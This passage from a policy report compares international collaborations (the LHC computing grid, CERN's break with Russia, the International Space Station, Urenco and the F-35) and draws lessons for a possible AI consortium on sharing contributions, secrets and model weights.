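The draft was strictest about data. A shortage of processing power would only delay the physicists' work, but they could not recreate a lost year of collisions. A site could not reduce its storage until it had arranged to move the affected files elsewhere. If it left the Grid, it had to keep its data accessible for at least a year after its other services ended. To withdraw, a funding agency had to give twelve months' notice and negotiate reasonable compensation.

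The Grid has usually provided more than its members promised. A presentation by Campana (2024) reported over 40 per cent extra capacity at the sites, although processing dipped during the energy crisis of winter 2022–23. From October 2025 to April 2026, the American sites serving the ALICE experiment supplied about 60 per cent more processing than they owed, according to ALICE-USA (2026).

That record is impressive for an unenforceable agreement, but some of the surplus comes from cautious promises. The American group had counted on what it called a very conservative 20 units from one supplementary computing cluster and received more than 100. It planned to count on 20 again for 2027. If missing a pledge is embarrassing and exceeding it has no downside, a sensible manager will promise less than the site can deliver.

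Pledges also have to keep up with demand while budgets often stay flat. The Grid's planners once expected the same money to buy about 15 per cent more computing each year. By October 2025 they had lowered the estimate for processors to 10 per cent, give or take five, according to Letts and Di Girolamo (2025). At 10 per cent, a flat budget would increase capacity by about 60 per cent over five years instead of doubling it, so the experiments could run short of computing even if the agencies spent all the money they promised.

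Dozens of countries have pooled computing through the Grid for two decades without a common budget or a binding contract. But the work is unusually easy to divide because each collision is a separate event. A computer in Canada can process one without waiting for a computer in Italy to finish another. If a site fails, its jobs can run elsewhere or wait in a queue. The sites are also fairly small. A million cores across 165 sites, the number in 2023, is about 6,000 ordinary processor cores per site. Training a frontier model, by contrast, requires a great many specialised chips that constantly exchange results.

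### The break with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN from 1991 but never a member state. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN, including several hundred from JINR, according to Physics Today. The Council suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion. In December 2023 it decided not to renew the five-year cooperation agreement with Russia, which ended on 30 November 2024.

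Ending cooperation with Russia was much easier than removing a member from ITER would be, because CERN only had to let an agreement expire. The Council ended the memoranda for the experiments on the same day. The decision did not affect Russian scientists employed by institutes outside Russia, as World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* explains. CERN kept its separate agreement with JINR but allows no new joint projects. Critics object that Russia supplies nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget, while supporters want to keep one channel to Russia open.

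Russia had promised equipment for the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade that will produce many more collisions. *Summary and status of HL-LHC Collaborations* (Di Girolamo, 2022) lists ten agreements for which the money never arrived. The equipment they covered included collimators, which remove stray particles from the beam, and 1,000 ionisation chambers, which measure radiation. CERN decided to make the parts itself, buy them from industry, find other partners or drop them from the project.

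In 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian institutes were already receiving their funds late, so CERN took over a few urgent items, according to its *Overview of collaboration status and situation with Russian in-kind*. Managers of an in-kind project should probably watch for late payments to a partner's factories, which can signal trouble well before a delivery is missed.

*CERN Status and News* (Mnich, 2023) describes how CERN and its partners covered the gap. CERN set aside 40 million francs for the accelerator parts, about 3 per cent of one year's budget. Sanctions affected another 19.8 million francs' worth of contributions to the upgrades of CMS and ATLAS, the other large detector. ATLAS divided its missing share among the institutes working on the same part of the detector, while CMS spread the cost across the whole collaboration. Other funding agencies took over Russia's contribution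 of 2.3 million francs a year to the cost of running the experiments.

People were harder to replace. Mnich estimated that the experiments could lose the equivalent of 80 full-time staff essential to their operation. CERN and its partners spent more than two years helping such staff find jobs at other institutes and passing on their knowledge. About 90 scientists found new affiliations and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

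Politics also made the rule on publishing harder to follow, although nobody was trying to keep the physics secret. The LHC collaborations could not agree on how to list Russian institutes on their papers, and the dispute delayed more than 100 papers. They eventually kept the scientists' names but replaced their institutes' names with a neutral phrase about a cooperation agreement.

### The upgrade in 2026

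CERN could absorb Russia's departure partly because in-kind contributions were only about 9.5 per cent of the upgrade's cost in 2022. But the United States accounted for 66 million of the 94 million francs of credited in-kind value listed in Jensen (2023), including nearly 60 million for triplet magnets. These do the same job as the magnets that broke in 2007, and the beams must pass through them to reach the experiments. If the United States had withdrawn instead of Russia, 40 million francs would not have been enough to replace its contributions.

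Contributions can also change form. Serbia had planned to supply supports for the equipment but paid cash instead. Japan agreed to provide more equipment, which Jensen expected to raise its share of the in-kind total to about 20 per cent.

CERN switched off the LHC at the end of June 2026 to install the upgrade. Crews are replacing more than 1.2 kilometres of the machine, and CERN expects the upgraded collider to start in 2030. Other parts of the accelerator complex should gradually return to operation from mid-2028, according to CERN's *Long Shutdown 3*.

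The original in-kind agreements mostly ended when CERN accepted a finished part. As delays accumulated, the project's managers concluded that they should extend the agreements to cover final testing and installation, because the people who had built the parts understood them best.

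## How the International Space Station joins modules that its partners own

On the International Space Station, a partner still owns a module after delivering it and has to keep it working in orbit, whereas most of CERN's outside suppliers were originally finished with a part once the laboratory accepted it. Five partners run the station: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries acting through the European Space Agency (ESA). Crews have lived on board continuously since November 2000.

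NASA began the project in 1984 and brought in Europe, Japan and Canada in 1988. In 1993, Russia accepted an invitation to join. The partners then negotiated new rules, the *Agreement concerning Cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998), published in full in the Dutch treaty series *Tractatenblad*. Each partner pays for its own modules and for a share of the common operating costs, and the partners try to settle what they owe one another without exchanging money.

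### One partner in charge

Each partner registers its modules as its own space objects and keeps legal jurisdiction over them, and over its own citizens anywhere on board. A module usually belongs to the partner that built it, but Zarya, the first module in orbit, belongs to the United States because NASA paid a Russian company to build it.

The agreement puts the United States in charge of overall management, engineering and safety requirements. NASA, the largest contributor, is therefore also the central organisation, whereas the ITER Organization contributes no parts of its own. The other partners manage their own modules and can decide alone on design questions that affect only those modules. Under NASA's memorandum of understanding with ESA (1998), ESA writes the detailed safety plans for its hardware and NASA confirms that they are at least as strict as the station's overall rules.

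NASA's authority doesn't extend to its partners' budgets. Every financial promise in the agreement depends on a government's normal funding procedures, and a partner that runs short of money only has to notify and consult the others. The partners also waive most damage claims against one another. If a fault in a Japanese experiment wrecked an American one, NASA couldn't sue Japan unless someone had caused the damage deliberately.

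A government or company from outside the partnership can own a module or use a laboratory only if every partner agrees. China is the most important country outside the partnership. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a clause in NASA's funding laws, has also barred the agency from working directly with the Chinese government without special authorisation. Exclusion didn't stop China from learning how to build a station of its own, Tiangong. It launched the first module in 2021 and completed the basic structure in 2022.

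### How the partners share the station

The space station's partners agreed on fixed percentages of use, whereas ITER's negotiators gave every part a credited value in an artificial currency. A station partner that supplies a laboratory keeps much of the space in it, and one that supplies infrastructure, such as solar panels or a robotic arm, receives space in other partners' laboratories. The table shows the shares in the memorandum between NASA and ESA.

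| Partner | Space in its own laboratories | Space in others' laboratories | Power and crew time for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% of Europe's and Japan's | 76.6% |
| Japan | 51% | none | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% | none | 8.3% |
| Canada | has no laboratory | equivalent of 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese space | 2.3% |
| Russia | 100% | none | keeps what it provides |

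The last column covers the resources the four non-Russian partners share. Suppose Europe's laboratory, Columbus, had room for 100 identical experiments, and the crew had 100 hours for research outside the Russian section. Europe could run 51 of the experiments but would receive 8.3 of the hours. Europe gives up almost half of its laboratory because Columbus cannot work without American electricity and the rest of the station.

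These percentages don't change if a module costs more than its builder expected, so nobody has to audit a partner's spending to work out its share. Partners can also barter or sell their shares. An AI consortium could divide time on its computers in much the same way, although it would probably want to revise the percentages as members added new chips.

### Two modules for one launch

The European Space Agency (ESA) planned to launch its Columbus laboratory on the US space shuttle but didn't want to pay NASA in cash. In October 1997, the two agencies signed a barter agreement in Turin. NASA would launch Columbus with its first set of experiments. In return, ESA would supply two connecting modules, Node 2 and Node 3, along with freezers, spare parts and software support.

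As with other in-kind contributions, ESA could spend the money in Europe. *No Exchange of Funds* (Veldhuyzen and Grifoni, 1999) estimated that the station barters had created more than €300 million of additional work for European industry. The Italian company Alenia built the nodes, and FlightGlobal reported that this work would greatly reduce the shortfall Italy had accumulated under ESA's fair-return policy.

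The exchange became more complicated when NASA changed what it wanted. Its requests led to two amendments, which ESA describes in its summary of the station barters:

- In August 2000, ESA agreed to redesign the nodes to take over functions of a planned American living module. NASA took over the purchase of American equipment for Node 3. ESA still came out behind financially, but it accepted this because it expected the equipment to cost far more than NASA had estimated.
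- In July 2002, ESA agreed to further changes. In exchange, NASA no longer required nine refrigerator-freezers and a spare, and accepted a single test unit. It also gave ESA credit towards astronaut training and dropped a claim left over from another barter, in which ESA had promised two observation domes and NASA had later asked for only one.

The two sides avoided having to agree on a cash price for each change only because they had so many other things to trade. Two members with a single exchange between them would have found it much harder to keep their trade even.

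The barter protected Europe from a higher launch price but not from a delay. The 1998 memorandum set October 2002 as the target launch date for Columbus, but the shuttle did not carry it up until February 2008. Node 3, the last item ESA owed, was ready to leave Turin in May 2009, according to ESA's *The European-built Node 3 module is ready to leave Turin* (2009). ESA acknowledges that barter makes each side depend on the other's schedule.

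Japan had a worse experience. It was building a centrifuge for biology research, and a module to house it, in exchange for shuttle flights for its own laboratory. In September 2005 NASA decided that it no longer needed either, according to *Space Stations*, a briefing for the US Congress (Smith, 2006). The same could happen to a member of an AI consortium if it spent two years preparing a dataset that the central organisation then decided not to use.

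### What engineers could tell each other

Modules from different countries have to share air, power, cooling and data through a common opening, so their builders need to know a lot about one another's hardware. Under the 1998 agreement, partners normally exchange data for interfaces, integration and safety without restrictions. If another partner needs detailed design or manufacturing data for one of those purposes, the owner can supply it with a marking that limits its use.

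Export-controlled, commercially confidential and classified material each have their own marking. The first two markings can limit the recipient to using the material for its own duties on the station, and forbid it to pass the material beyond its contractors without the owner's written permission. The recipient has to write these limits into its contracts, and the limits still apply if it leaves the partnership. Nobody has to transfer classified material. For a project that uses rocket and missile technology, these rules are more practical than ITER's broad licences, but they rely on the recipient's honesty, because marking a drawing doesn't stop an engineer from remembering it.

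As at ITER, no government has to break its own export laws. In the United States, those laws include the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and some space technology. Under ITAR, explaining a controlled design to a foreign colleague counts as exporting it, even if both people are in the United States.

Suppose an American engineer is helping an Italian colleague connect a node to the American laboratory. The American can normally provide the hatch dimensions, the voltage and the temperature of the cooling water, but may need a licence to explain how the American company designed its control software. This may be true even if the Italian is only trying to find out why two systems don't work together, so the engineers have to plan some technical conversations around what the licence allows.

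Exchanging data between companies is harder still. The agreement requires the partners' agencies to exchange the data they need, within their national laws. It only requires governments to do their best to process requests quickly when the exchange is between private firms. This matters because companies such as Boeing, NASA's main contractor, did much of the engineering.

But export rules were probably not the main reason for the station's delays. *Cost Control Problems Are Worsening* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, attributed Boeing's overruns to late drawings and parts, rework, subcontractor problems and mistakes. It did not list export licensing among the causes, although licensing may have delayed some of the drawings.

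The patent law that applies to an invention made on board depends on the module where it was made, whatever the inventor's nationality. If a Japanese astronaut invents something in Columbus, Europe's laboratory, the law treats it as invented in Europe. A partner that owns a module doesn't automatically own the data that other people produce there. The owner also can't use its own secrecy laws to stop a foreign inventor from seeking a patent in another partner country, provided that country can keep sensitive applications secret.

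The rule is simple because an experiment happens in one module at a time. If an AI consortium trained a model on computers in three countries at once, it would need another way to agree on who owns the model.

### Waiting for Zvezda

Russia's most important contribution was Zvezda, a module with living quarters, life support and engines. The engines help keep the station from gradually falling back to Earth. Other modules could go up first, but a crew couldn't live on the station permanently until Zvezda arrived.

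Zvezda was also the first module that Russia itself had to pay for, and by late 1995 NASA was worried that the money wasn't reaching the factory. Russian officials repeatedly told NASA that they would solve the problem, but in the autumn of 1996 Russia formally notified the agency that the module would be late. NASA initially planned for a delay of eight months, but Zvezda didn't reach orbit until July 2000, more than two years late.

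NASA started building an Interim Control Module in case Zvezda never arrived or Russia failed to supply the cargo ships needed to raise the station's orbit. The module could temporarily replace Zvezda's engines but not its living quarters. The table shows the costs and planned payments from GAO's *Russian Commitment and Cost Control Problems* (1999).

| Protection against Russian failure | Estimated cost |
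|---|---|
| Interim Control Module and changes to Zarya | $261 million |
| Permanent American propulsion module | $540 million |
| Changes to the space shuttle | $90 million |
| Cargo carriers | $100 million |
| Payment to Russia in 1998 | $60 million |
| Planned payment to Russia in 1999 | $100 million |

These items add up to about $1.15 billion, close to NASA's total estimate of $1.2 billion. In return for the 1998 payment, NASA received storage space in the Russian section and 4,000 hours of crew time that had belonged to Russia. NASA valued the time at about $11,000 an hour, or $44 million, so the storage space presumably accounted for most of the other $16 million. NASA officials checked Russian contracts and payment records to make sure the money reached the suppliers.

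NASA never used most of the hardware in the plan. By 2000, the cost of the Interim Control Module had risen to $210 million from NASA's first estimate of about $100 million, according to Flight International. The module was due to be ready that December, but NASA stopped work on it in October because Zvezda had arrived safely. NASA cancelled the permanent propulsion module in March 2001, according to SpaceRef. It therefore probably spent well below $1.2 billion on the backup.

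The nearly finished backup may have been useful in negotiations. In February 2000, NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, accused Russia of "dragging its feet", demanded a launch by the end of August and hinted that Russia might have to leave the project. RussianSpaceWeb reports that Russian officials replied the next day that they were working towards a June launch, almost two months earlier than planned. They missed that date by only a few weeks. But Zvezda was almost complete by then, so the ultimatum may not have made much difference.

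Waiting also made it harder for NASA to insist on its standards. Zvezda didn't meet the station's requirements for protection against orbital debris, and it was noisy enough to endanger the crew's hearing. NASA planned to waive the debris requirement for the launch and add shielding about three and a half years later. It estimated the risk of a puncture before then at less than 10 per cent. An AI consortium that had waited years for a partner's model could face similar pressure to accept it even if it had failed a safety test.

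NASA had expected Russia's participation to speed up the project by 15 months and save $1.6 billion. By 1998, according to Smith, a NASA official conceded that it had instead added $1 billion to the cost. Boeing also contributed to the station's financial problems, and by 1999 it was expecting an overrun of $986 million. NASA took $110 million from the station's research budget to help pay for the backup plan for Zvezda's delay, and expected to postpone some experiments.

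NASA's inspector general criticised the agency in March 1999 for not having a complete contingency plan with estimated costs. NASA agreed that it needed the estimates but wanted to keep these out of the plan because they were sensitive. A partner that knew exactly how much its failure would cost NASA could presumably have asked for more help. For a consortium with a tight schedule, the more basic lesson is to start a backup before a critical supplier admits that it is late. NASA began work on its substitute in early 1997, and it still wasn't ready when Zvezda was launched.

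### The law against paying Russia

The United States had used the station partly to change Russia's behaviour. In 1993, it objected to a Russian contract to sell India advanced rocket engines and the knowledge to build them. According to Smith, American officials could accept the sale of the engines but not of the knowledge. Russia agreed to follow international limits on missile exports, and the United States agreed to pay it $400 million for cooperation on the station. By 1998, NASA had paid Russia about $800 million under this and other station contracts.

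After continued reports that Russian organisations were helping Iran build missiles, Congress passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act in 2000. It barred most American payments to Russia for the station, in cash or in kind, unless the president certified that Russia was working to prevent such help and that its space agency had not provided any for at least a year. Neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush made that certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008).

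The ban became a serious problem after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its crew. NASA grounded the other shuttles, and Russia's Soyuz capsules became the only way to reach the station. The partners reduced the crew from three to two to save supplies. Congress had said in 1993 that Russian participation "should enhance and not enable" the station, but the station now couldn't operate without Russia.

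The shuttle flew again in July 2005, but NASA grounded the fleet again because of a problem on that flight. By then Russia had provided almost all of the free Soyuz services it had agreed to in 1996, and it expected payment from 2006. Smith and Squassoni (2005), in *The International Space Station and the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA)*, called the choice between access to the station and pressure on Russia a "classic policy dilemma". Congress chose access and allowed payments for the station until the start of 2012, but also extended the law's penalties to cover trade with Syria.

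NASA soon needed another exemption because it was going to retire the shuttle and had no replacement. Building a Soyuz took three years, so NASA had to order one in 2008 to have it in 2012. Russia's war with Georgia that August made some members of Congress reluctant to agree, but that September Congress extended the exemption to July 2016. After the last shuttle flight in 2011, NASA depended on Soyuz for crew transport until SpaceX's Crew Dragon carried astronauts to the station in 2020. The price of a Soyuz seat rose from a little over $20 million to more than $80 million over the years NASA bought them.

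The partnership survived the loss of *Columbia* because it had two independent ways of reaching orbit. But when only one remained, the United States had to weaken its own sanctions to keep using the station. A government that relied on a partner's data centre for a large share of a consortium's computing power might face a similar choice.

### Why Russia hasn't left

Any country can withdraw from the 1998 agreement with a year's notice. Canada's robotic arm is essential for assembling and maintaining the station, so if Canada leaves, it must give the United States the hardware, drawings, software and spare parts needed to keep the Canadian equipment working, in return for fair compensation. The agreement contains no equivalent rule for Russia, although its Zvezda module is at least as important as the arm.

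Russia has threatened to leave the station more than once. In 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin said Russia would end its role in 2020. The consultancy Teal Group (2014) pointed to the unused Interim Control Module as a possible substitute. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Rogozin, who by then led the Russian space agency Roscosmos, suggested that the station might fall out of orbit without Russia's help. His successor, Yuri Borisov, announced in July that Russia would leave "after 2024". But in 2023, Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

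Russia had nowhere else to send its cosmonauts, since its planned national station was years from completion. The Russian section also depends on the United States for much of its electricity. The 1998 plans included a Russian power module that would have made the section more self-sufficient, but the partners later dropped that module. NASA still needed Russia's engines and cargo ships to help maintain the station's orbit. NASA and Roscosmos have continued to carry each other's crew members, so that both would still have someone on board if either agency's spacecraft stopped flying.

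This mutual dependence has probably done more to hold the partnership together than the agreement's weak exit rules. It requires little trust but exposes each side to faults in the other's equipment. Zvezda has been leaking air for years, and NASA's inspector general reported that the leak had grown significantly worse in 2024. Since then, NASA has closed the hatch between the American and Russian sections whenever a spacecraft docks with Zvezda, in case the module fails, according to *Axiom manned mission delayed further because of new Zvezda leaks on ISS* on the space blog Behind the Black.

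The partners also have to agree on how to end the project, because they can't safely abandon a station of more than 400 tonnes in orbit. In 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will push the station down into a remote part of the ocean. By July 2026, Russia and the United States had a joint plan to end operations at the end of 2030, according to a Chinese news report (Wu, 2026).

The date was under discussion again by October. Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, said that operating until 2030 would mean sinking the station in 2031 or 2032, according to RIA Novosti's *Bakanov comments on the US request to extend the ISS* (2026). First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said Russia and its partners were discussing whether to keep the station running until 2032. Russia may soon have another station to use, since Sputnik's *Russia is discussing an extension of the space station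 to 2032 with its partners* (2026) reports that it still plans to start launching its own in 2028.

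## Uranium centrifuges and the F-35 as consortia with secrets to protect

Urenco and the F-35 programme had far more to lose from a single leak than the space station did. Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded in 1971, enriches uranium with centrifuges that can produce either fuel for power stations or material for bombs. It lost its centrifuge designs to an employee of a subcontractor. The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries, and an enemy who learned how to detect it could shoot it down. The programme lost data from a small supplier in Australia, and later expelled Turkey, whose firms made about a thousand of the aircraft's parts.

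Urenco and the F-35 are better evidence about secrecy than about in-kind contributions, because neither project relied mainly on them. Urenco's founders brought designs and know-how to a company they owned in equal thirds, and the F-35's partners paid cash towards its development.

### Three governments and one company

All three governments had been developing gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, before they agreed to combine their work and signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo in March 1970. The UK government published the text in *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). A Joint Committee with one representative from each country supervises the company. All its decisions must be unanimous, so any of the three can block the transfer of centrifuge information to another country, the export of equipment or the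 choice of a site for a major plant.

The treaty also limits competition between the company and its founding governments, none of which may exploit centrifuges commercially on its own. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the company, and can go ahead alone only if the company hasn't accepted within four months. ITER's members made no such promise, so China can build its own tokamak.

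Negotiators also agreed on a way to pay for know-how. Each country gave the company a free licence to use its existing centrifuge technology. Once the company had chosen its first joint design, three evaluators would judge how much each country's technology had contributed to it and set a royalty. In a hypothetical case, if they credited Britain with half of the design and the other two countries with a quarter each, and set the royalty at 2 per cent, then a company that committed itself to plants worth £100 million would owe Britain £1 million and the others £500,000 each. An AI consortium could pay members for their training methods in the same way.

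Under the treaty's security annex, a country that receives a secret document can't lower its classification without the consent of the country that wrote it. Documents cross borders by diplomatic bag or other agreed secure means. Before a foreign visitor enters a restricted area, the visitor's own government must state in writing how long the permission lasts and the highest level of secret it covers. If secrets go missing, or someone reasonably suspects they have, the country concerned must inform its partners "without delay".

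Each government applies these rules on its own territory, though. The Joint Committee can ask the national security agencies for reports, but the treaty gives it no inspectors to check how those agencies handle secrets. Only the country where a leak happens can investigate and prosecute it.

After ten years, any member could leave with a year's notice. A member that left would still have to protect the secrets and keep its promise not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. International inspectors help enforce that promise by weighing the uranium and measuring how enriched it is, but nobody can take a similar inventory of the copies of a computer file.

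### How a translator reached the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in May 1972. Within a week he had visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). FDO was part of a company that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, not part of Urenco itself, according to a book excerpt by David Albright on Simon & Schuster's website. So the British and German governments were relying on a firm several contracts away from them to choose its staff carefully.

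The Dutch authorities vetted Khan very lightly. He filled in a questionnaire and wrote that he planned to become a Dutch citizen soon, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*.

According to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, FDO hired Khan to work on secret documents, and a misunderstanding led to his working on Urenco's. One passage in the file suggests that his clearance covered only the lowest level of classified material, while another suggests that it extended to secret documents. Either way, all three governments should have agreed before a citizen of a fourth country joined the project. A security officer later had to retire for failing to tell the Joint Committee about him.

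Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that Urenco was going to produce at Almelo. The Dutch were responsible for guarding a secret that West Germany had contributed. Khan was allowed to take documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and someone saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. He asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him, and staff received offers of trips to Pakistan. By 1975 there was enough suspicion to remove him from centrifuge work. He went to Pakistan that year and stayed, but kept contacting Urenco's staff and contractors for more information.

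The British file contains no sign that Khan took the job to steal anything. *Part 1* suggests he may have changed his mind after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, though it warns against relying on a single file. If he did, even a thorough check in 1972 might have found nothing. The Dutch could have reviewed his access after the Indian test, but nobody did.

Officials also assumed that anyone with the right clearance could safely see centrifuge designs. The clearance system protected classified information in general and was not designed to stop nuclear technology from spreading to other countries. An AI consortium could make the same mistake if it accepted each member's ordinary security clearances without asking which governments, employers or relatives a person might want to help.

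### Four years of silence

The treaty required prompt reporting, but the Joint Committee did not discuss the allegations until June 1979, about four years after Khan had lost his access, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1979), the record of the British Parliament. That December, Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, who assured her that his government was doing everything possible to prevent a repeat.

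The following month, the MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain. Thatcher replied that a Dutch working party had examined how far officials understood the importance of Khan's activities, but that she couldn't discuss its findings because Britain had received the report in confidence (Hansard (1980)).

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975, later gave another explanation. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he told a Dutch broadcaster that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more. This is one politician's recollection, many years later. If it is accurate, an intelligence agency outside the consortium knew about the suspected leak before two of the consortium's three members did.

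A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction on procedural grounds. By then he was running an enrichment programme in Pakistan. In February 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993, according to the Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland. The breach at one subcontractor had therefore helped these three countries as well as Pakistan.

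Even with the designs, Pakistan still had to order equipment from abroad, build a plant and learn to run it, which gave other governments years to intervene. They would not have comparable time after a theft of model weights.

### Centrifuges in a black box

Urenco later found a way to let other countries use its centrifuges without showing them how the machines worked, an arrangement called *black-box access*.

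The United States was the first important case. Urenco and several American utilities applied in 1991 to build a plant in Louisiana but withdrew the application in 1998, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*. Their partnership obtained a licence in 2006 for a plant in New Mexico, which began operating in 2010. A 1992 treaty between the United States and Urenco's three governments made the plant possible. The centrifuges arrived "black-boxed", so the United States received no sensitive nuclear technology, as McGoldrick (2011) explains in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*.

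France joined on different terms. Its state-controlled nuclear company, Areva, wanted to replace an old enrichment plant that used a lot of electricity. Under a treaty the four governments signed in Cardiff in 2005, Urenco moved its centrifuge development and manufacturing into a new firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). Urenco and Areva each own half of ETC and buy centrifuges from it, but they compete with each other to sell enriched uranium.

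Owning half of ETC gives Areva no right to see the designs. The treaty, published by the UK government as *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), gives shareholders no access to classified information "by reason of such shareholding". Anyone who sees a document classified confidential or higher needs a clearance and a specific reason to read it. Someone from outside the four countries also needs approval from a committee on which each government has a veto. The treaty thus requires the step that the Dutch had missed with Khan.

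No black-box arrangement can keep everything about a centrifuge secret. Nuclear regulators need some information about the machine to judge whether it is safe, and the people who assemble it inevitably see parts of it. Hibbs and Rengifo's *Would Urenco’s Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (2013) describes these as "gray" areas. In the United States, a small number of people at the regulator and at Urenco's subsidiary received classified design information under formal agreements. An AI consortium that wanted an independent body to test its model would need similar exceptions.

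Secrecy rules can also keep suppliers from seeing data produced with their own technology. American law treats some data from enrichment plants as nuclear secrets, even when the machines are foreign. A later treaty, in the UK government's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), therefore needed a special procedure to let ETC see such data from future American plants that used its centrifuges. The treaty also prohibits passing the data to countries outside the agreement. Similarly, if the country hosting an AI consortium classified the results of a training method, the member that supplied the method could need special permission to see them.

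Black boxes seem to have worked well for Urenco, but a black box protects only the design inside it. Russia has supplied China with centrifuge technology on similar terms, according to McGoldrick, and China has since developed its own centrifuges. It isn't clear how much, if anything, China learned from the Russian machines.

The closest AI equivalent of a sealed centrifuge is a model that stays on its owner's computers and answers partners' questions over a network. This is safer in one respect, because the partner never has the machine in its own building. But a partner can collect the model's answers and use them to train an imitation, whereas enriched uranium reveals almost nothing about the centrifuge that made it.

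### Tiers of partners and competition for work

The F-35 programme began in 2001. Partner countries joined in three tiers, and a higher tier brought more influence over the aircraft's requirements, but the United States stayed in charge and the American company Lockheed Martin led design and assembly. Britain was the only first-tier partner and contributed about $2 billion to development. Italy and the Netherlands formed the second tier, and Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway the third. Turkey contributed about $175 million.

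Firms in partner countries could compete for contracts, but their governments had no guarantee of a fair return. The main contractor, Lockheed Martin, could therefore in principle choose the best supplier, whereas ITER had to let several members learn to make the same part. But Lockheed Martin also reserved some work for partners' firms because it wanted their governments to buy the aircraft.

Turkey's case suggests that fair return, where a country's share of the work matches its spending, survived in the F-35 programme without a rule requiring it. Turkey expected more than $9 billion of work over the life of the programme, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lockheed*, and planned to buy as many as 100 jets. At the programme's target price of $80 million each, 100 jets would have cost about $8 billion. The expected work was worth around fifty times what Turkey had paid towards development,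 but only slightly more than it planned to spend on aircraft.

Competition for parts didn't prevent overruns. In 2010, the US Defense Department raised the programme's estimated cost by $162.7 billion and extended deliveries by five to six years. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) attributes this mainly to starting the programme without enough knowledge of the critical technologies and building aircraft while engineers were still changing the design. Neither problem came from having foreign partners.

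### A fighter without its source code

An F-35 depends on millions of lines of software. The United States has not shared the *source code*, the version programmers write and can read, with any partner. The aircraft carries a translated version that its computers can run but people can't easily understand or change.

Britain objected, and in 2006 its defence procurement minister, Paul Drayson, warned American senators that Britain might not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and maintain them independently. The United States offered assurances on that point, and Britain signed the next agreement later that year. In 2009 an American programme official confirmed that no partner would receive the code.

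Partners can still adapt some of the data the software uses. Each aircraft carries a *mission data file*, which helps it recognise radars and other threats in the places where it will fly. Britain and Australia prepare their files in a shared laboratory at an American air base in Florida. This lets them add information about a new threat without seeing how the rest of the software works.

Secrecy affected the Defense Department too. When it decided to replace ALIS, the system that manages the F-35's maintenance and spare parts, GAO listed the department's access to the necessary data as one of the main uncertainties. A government can pay for most of a project and still depend on what its contractor is willing or obliged to hand over. An AI consortium that hired a private company to train its model could face the same problem.

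The F-35 seems a closer precedent than a centrifuge because its secrets include software, but sharing the jet gives away less than sharing a model's weights. A partner can fly an F-35 for decades without learning enough to rewrite its software, whereas a partner with the weights can change the model's behaviour through further training, even without seeing the original training code. The consortium could withhold that code and still have given away most of what it wanted to protect.

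### A break-in at a small supplier

Around July 2016, an intruder got into the computers of an Australian defence subcontractor and took about 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the F-35 and other military aircraft. The firm had about 50 employees, only one of whom looked after its computers. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, did not learn of the theft until November 2016. One of its officials described the break-in at a conference in Sydney in October 2017.

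The intruder hadn't needed great skill, because the firm had left a known software flaw unrepaired for a year and some of its systems still had their default passwords. The Australian government said that the stolen data was commercially sensitive but not classified, although American export controls applied to some of it. The firm had received the data legally under a licence, but this did not ensure that its network was secure.

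The damage was probably limited because the firm had only the information it needed for its own work. Dividing a project among many suppliers gives thieves more places to attack, but each may hold less information. Intruders had also taken F-35 data from contractors in the United States, so keeping all the work there would not have prevented theft.

In the same way, an AI consortium could limit what it gives a supplier of data or tests. Restricting access to the weights would be much harder, because a company that runs a model for customers ordinarily needs all of them, whereas a company that makes one bracket for an aircraft doesn't need the engine drawings.

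### Removing Turkey in weeks and its parts in years

Turkey was both a partner and a supplier in the F-35 programme when it decided to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The United States feared that the system's radars could gather information on how to detect the F-35 if they operated near it, a concern that did not depend on showing that Turkey had leaked anything. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, called the S-400 a "Russian intelligence collection platform".

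In early June 2019, Lord announced steps to wind down Turkey's participation but said none was irreversible (U.S. Department of Defense, 2019). The first parts of the S-400 arrived in July, and the United States removed Turkey from the programme on 17 July. It kept the aircraft Turkey had paid for and later diverted some to its own air force, Janes reported.

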